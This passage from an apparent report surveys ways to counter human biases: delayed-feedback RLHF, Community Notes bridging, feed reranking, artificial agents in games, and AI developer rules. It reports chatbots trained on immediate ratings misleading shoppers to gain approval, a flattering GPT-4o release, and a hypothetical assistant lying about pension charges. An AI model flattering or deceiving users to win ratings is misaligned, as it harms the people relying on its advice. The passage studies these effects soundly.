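Delayed ratings have produced much larger effects in experiments with chatbots. In ordinary RLHF, people rate advice before anyone has acted on it, so a chatbot can earn a high score by making them too optimistic. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the chatbot advises a simulated shopper, who decides whether to buy. Another language model then works out whether the product meets the shopper's needs before a simulated judge rates the advice. The outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

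The researchers also measured how good each purchase was. A shopper who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys an unsuitable product scores −1. For a suitable product, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $400 scores 0.8.

They then had 200 people shop with help from one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small language model.

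| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two versions seemed about equally good until people learned what they had bought. A company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one. In one example, which used an older model, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution. The version trained on immediate ratings said that two of the televisions had it, while the other correctly said that none did.

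This is strong evidence that immediate approval can reward bad advice, but weaker evidence about present bias. The shoppers had false beliefs about the products; they weren't choosing a small pleasure now over a larger one later. The method could also help with present bias if raters saw how a choice turned out for someone months later. But predicting how a person will feel about spending her savings is much harder for a simulator than checking a television's resolution.

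### How Community Notes scores a note

Some platforms try to counter in-group favouritism by rewarding content that people on opposing sides both approve of, an approach called bridging. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where users write short corrections to misleading posts and other users rate the corrections. According to *Community Notes* (2025), Meta modelled its own programme on X's.

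Raters can mark a note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful", as *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains. X's software then looks for the values that best predict all the ratings with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The software infers viewpoints from who agrees with whom, so nobody has to declare a political party. Raters with positive viewpoints form one camp and those with negative viewpoints form the other. The last term raises the predicted rating when the rater's and note's viewpoints have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ.

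Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. None is especially lenient or harsh, and μ is 0.3. Ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful).

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the 80 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Average rating from the 20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Average over all 100 raters | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.40 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.45 |

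Note A wins a simple vote because the larger camp strongly supports it. The formula attributes much of that support to the note's viewpoint, which leaves a helpfulness score of 0.30. In the version that *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reproduces, X labels a note helpful at 0.40 or above and unhelpful at −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings. X would therefore show note B under the post and keep note A hidden.

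Unlike the example, the real calculation also penalises large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on helpfulness and leniency as on viewpoints (0.15 against 0.03), so the software tends to attribute a note's good ratings to a shared viewpoint whenever that could explain them. This makes it harder for one camp to get a note published by voting together.

X publishes the code and data for Community Notes, so outsiders can check how it scores notes. *Request a Note* (2025) ran a copy of the scoring system and gave 99.7 per cent of notes the same status that X did. Few feeds let the public check their ranking this closely.

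But the method corrects for only one division. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X gives each rater a single viewpoint number to avoid reading too much into limited data, and that X expects to add more numbers as the data grows. If the number mainly separates left from right, a note can pass because both sides like it, even though everyone on both sides is from the same country. Its claims about foreigners might then not be properly tested. Bridging also takes no account of anyone outside the pool of raters, so if left and right agreed to ignore farm animals, that would count as consensus.

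### What the notes achieve

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimated that people repost a post on X 46.1 per cent less after a note appears under it. Total reposts, including those from before the note, fell by 11.6 per cent. The two figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposting had already happened by the time the note appeared.

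The correction causes part of this delay, because a note needs ratings from both camps before it can appear, and collecting them takes time. With a lower threshold, more notes would probably appear sooner, but so would more notes that only one side accepts.

These results concern the spread of misleading posts. They don't show whether people who read the notes become fairer to the other side.

### Turning down partisan hostility

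Two experiments tested that more directly by changing the order of people's feeds. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move polarising posts lower in people's X feeds. They measured affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. After ten days the gap had narrowed by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

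Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test around the 2024 American presidential election. Over six months, their extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and the rest received one of five alternatives:

- The first raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- Another did the same and also lowered posts containing insults, threats or moral outrage.
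- A third replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes.
- In the fourth, posts that a language model expected to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats took the place of other political posts.
- The last added stories from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics.

Averaged over all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points. The gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so this would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling slightly cooler towards their own party, and the rest from feeling slightly warmer towards the other. The effect on the researchers' broader index of polarisation was very small, at 0.027 standard deviations. General trust in people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Empathy for the other side and support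 for political violence didn't change detectably.

The effects on use varied by site. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. A company therefore can't assume that reducing hostility will lower viewing time.

But people also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline was largest for the feeds with added news and with posts that defied stereotypes. The news feed also produced one of the two clear reductions in polarisation, so that reduction seems to have come with a slightly worse experience for users. The other reduction came from the feed that moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down. That feed showed no significant decline in users' experience, which makes it the most promising of the five on this evidence.

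There is reason for caution about the polarisation result, which was one of ten main outcomes Stray and colleagues had chosen in advance and was significant only at the 5 per cent level. If none of the feeds had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40 per cent chance that at least one outcome would reach that level. In the result's favour, all five feeds moved polarisation in the same direction, and the average effect was close to Piccardi's. An earlier experiment by Levy, in which people subscribed to news from the other side, also narrowed the gap, by 0.96 points.

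The extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a stronger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and journalists would adapt their posts to the new ranking. That is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it.

### Artificial players who give to outsiders

Another approach is to put artificial agents into a group to set an example. *Using artificial agents to nudge outgroup altruism and reduce ingroup favoritism* (Igwe and Durrheim, 2024) tested this in a game with two groups of four. In each round, every player had one token to keep or give to someone in either group. The participants were university students who believed all the other players were human.

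In the first study, with 280 students and 120 agents, the agents gave every token to a randomly chosen outsider for 30 rounds. The outsiders who received these gifts became more generous across the group boundary. But the humans in the agents' own group, who were meant to follow their example, didn't. They gave much less to the agents in their group (0.52 on average) than to each other (0.82), on a measure that adjusts for the number of possible recipients. Players also rated these agents as less fair than the humans in their group. Favouritism ended up higher in groups with more agents.

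In the second study, with 360 students and another 120 agents, Igwe and Durrheim gave the agents a more tactful strategy. Each agent predicted which outsiders would return a favour and gave its token to one of them. If it found nobody suitable, it gave to its own group, which happened in about 30 per cent of cases. Favouritism was lower than in games without agents and fell further over the 15 rounds. The agents' own groups no longer shunned them.

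Even then, the agents changed behaviour through reciprocity rather than by example. When only one group contained agents, favouritism fell mainly in the other group, whose members were receiving the gifts. This fits Yamagishi's view that people favour insiders partly because they expect more from them. The effect may therefore not last once the gifts stop, which the study didn't test.

The method also depended on deception. Igwe and Durrheim told the students about the agents afterwards, but a company that planted artificial users in an online community would be influencing people who had no chance to object. In the second study, players rated the agents as more human than the real humans, so they probably couldn't have protected themselves by spotting the agents.

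### Help for a later self

Corrections for present bias can also use people's own plans. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let smartphone users set daily time limits for their own apps. The limits took effect the next day, so people chose them before they were tempted. Use of the most tempting apps fell by roughly a sixth. The economists estimated that self-control problems account for nearly a third of social media use.

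People chose the limits themselves, so this correction avoids most of the paternalism objection, but they have to know they need it. Allcott and colleagues found that people were only partly aware of their self-control problems, so some of those who would benefit most may set limits that are too loose, or set none.

"Future You", a chatbot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is designed to make people's later selves more vivid to them. A user describes her life and goals, and the chatbot replies as an imagined version of her at 60. In a study of 344 people, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found that a conversation with it reduced anxiety and made people feel more connected to their future selves. If weak connection to a later self contributes to present bias, the chatbot could help reduce that bias. But feeling more connected just after a chat doesn't show that people will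 save more. A stronger test would follow users for a year and compare their savings with those of people who had talked to an ordinary chatbot.

The chatbot also makes up the future it describes. A user who hears from a simulated 60-year-old doctor who is happy with life may work harder at medical school, or may mistake a guess for a forecast.

### Teaching models to consider animals

There is much less evidence on correcting speciesism. Singer and Tse found that ChatGPT was more likely to mention animals' suffering in 2025 than in 2023, but they compared different models. OpenAI had changed many things in between, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible or whether the newer answers were less useful to people who hadn't asked about animals.

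A controlled test would train only one of two identical copies of a model on material about animals' interests. Researchers could then ask both for recipes, farming advice and help with unrelated tasks. If the trained copy mentioned a cheap way to reduce suffering and was otherwise just as helpful, the correction would have had very little downside for users. If it lectured people who wanted a recipe, many would switch to another assistant. Researchers should also check whether the change lasts through later training, since developers keep adjusting their models after release.

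### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers also correct biases by writing down how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude deals directly with present bias. It says people should return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled. It accepts reliance on Claude only when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can just write it. But if she has said she wants to improve her skills, doing all the work for her would fulfil her request while undermining that goal.

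OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to be sycophantic. Like Anthropic, OpenAI wants its models to voice concerns about a user's choice but generally respect it, and to limit help that would harm other people.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ more in how far they invite a model to weigh moral considerations for itself. Anthropic asks Claude to use judgement, including about animal welfare, while OpenAI prefers to settle more questions through explicit rules about whose instructions take priority. Claude therefore has a clearer mandate to mention the hens when someone plans a chicken farm. But Anthropic's constitution doesn't specify a moral weight for a hen, or for a person who will be born in 2150, so two models could both follow it faithfully and give very different advice about the town's dam.

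A written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes, so researchers have to test models to find out whether the rules work. OpenAI's Model Spec already ruled out sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Written rules do give outsiders a standard to judge a model by, which they lack when a company's aims are visible only in its training data.

### What the European Union forbids

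Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques in certain circumstances. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, distorting their behaviour and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

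The ban doesn't require anyone to correct a bias, so a feed that reflects its users' impatience is probably legal unless it also manipulates them and does them significant harm. The ban can apply to corrections too, since a good motive is no defence if a deceptive technique causes harm. When the pension assistant exaggerates the charges, the lie could well meet all the conditions if it stops a man from paying off a ruinous debt. It probably doesn't if it leaves him richer, because the law requires significant harm. Kazeev and Phan's rule against lying is stricter and would forbid the lie in both cases.

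The Act counts only harm to people. If an assistant tricked shoppers into buying eggs from caged hens, the hens' suffering alone would not trigger the ban.
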